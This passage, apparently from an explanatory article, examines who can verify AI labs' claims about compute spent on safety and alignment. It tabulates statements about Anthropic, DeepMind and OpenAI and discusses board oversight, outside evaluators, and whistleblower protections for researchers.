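Brockman told Stratechery that "so much of the compute goes into safety and alignment," but outsiders have no way to test that. He might mean research, monitoring, or the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. He gave no figure, though OpenAI's directors could ask for one.

| Statement | Who can check it now |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's total spending on compute | anyone who reads its filings |
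| DeepMind has first claim on Google's chips | Google's executives and directors |
| Anthropic never goes below its minimum for model development | Anthropic's managers and directors |
| Safety took about 6% of Anthropic's research compute for one week in July | Anthropic, from its own labels |
| Much of OpenAI's compute goes to safety | OpenAI's managers and directors |
| A lab refuses its safety team's requests | the people who ask and the people who refuse |

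Directors can check far more than they appear to, but only if they know what to ask. A director who asks what share of computing power goes to safety will get a percentage based on management's definition of safety work. It would be more useful to ask how many chip-hours each safety team requested and received, how old the chips were, and what happened to the projects that managers turned down.

The outside evaluators now working inside OpenAI will probably notice if a test they consider necessary can't run for lack of chips. They don't assess the compute budget, so they would be less likely to notice a five-year research program that never started.

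The public still learns about disputes inside labs mostly from people who leave. Dai, Goldie and Leike spoke after they had resigned, and Shazeer's note to his team appeared in a newspaper months after he had left. California's law protects some employees who report a serious public danger. But a researcher whose only complaint is a three-month wait for chips would find it hard to show that the delay was dangerous, especially if the experiment was meant to test whether the model was dangerous.
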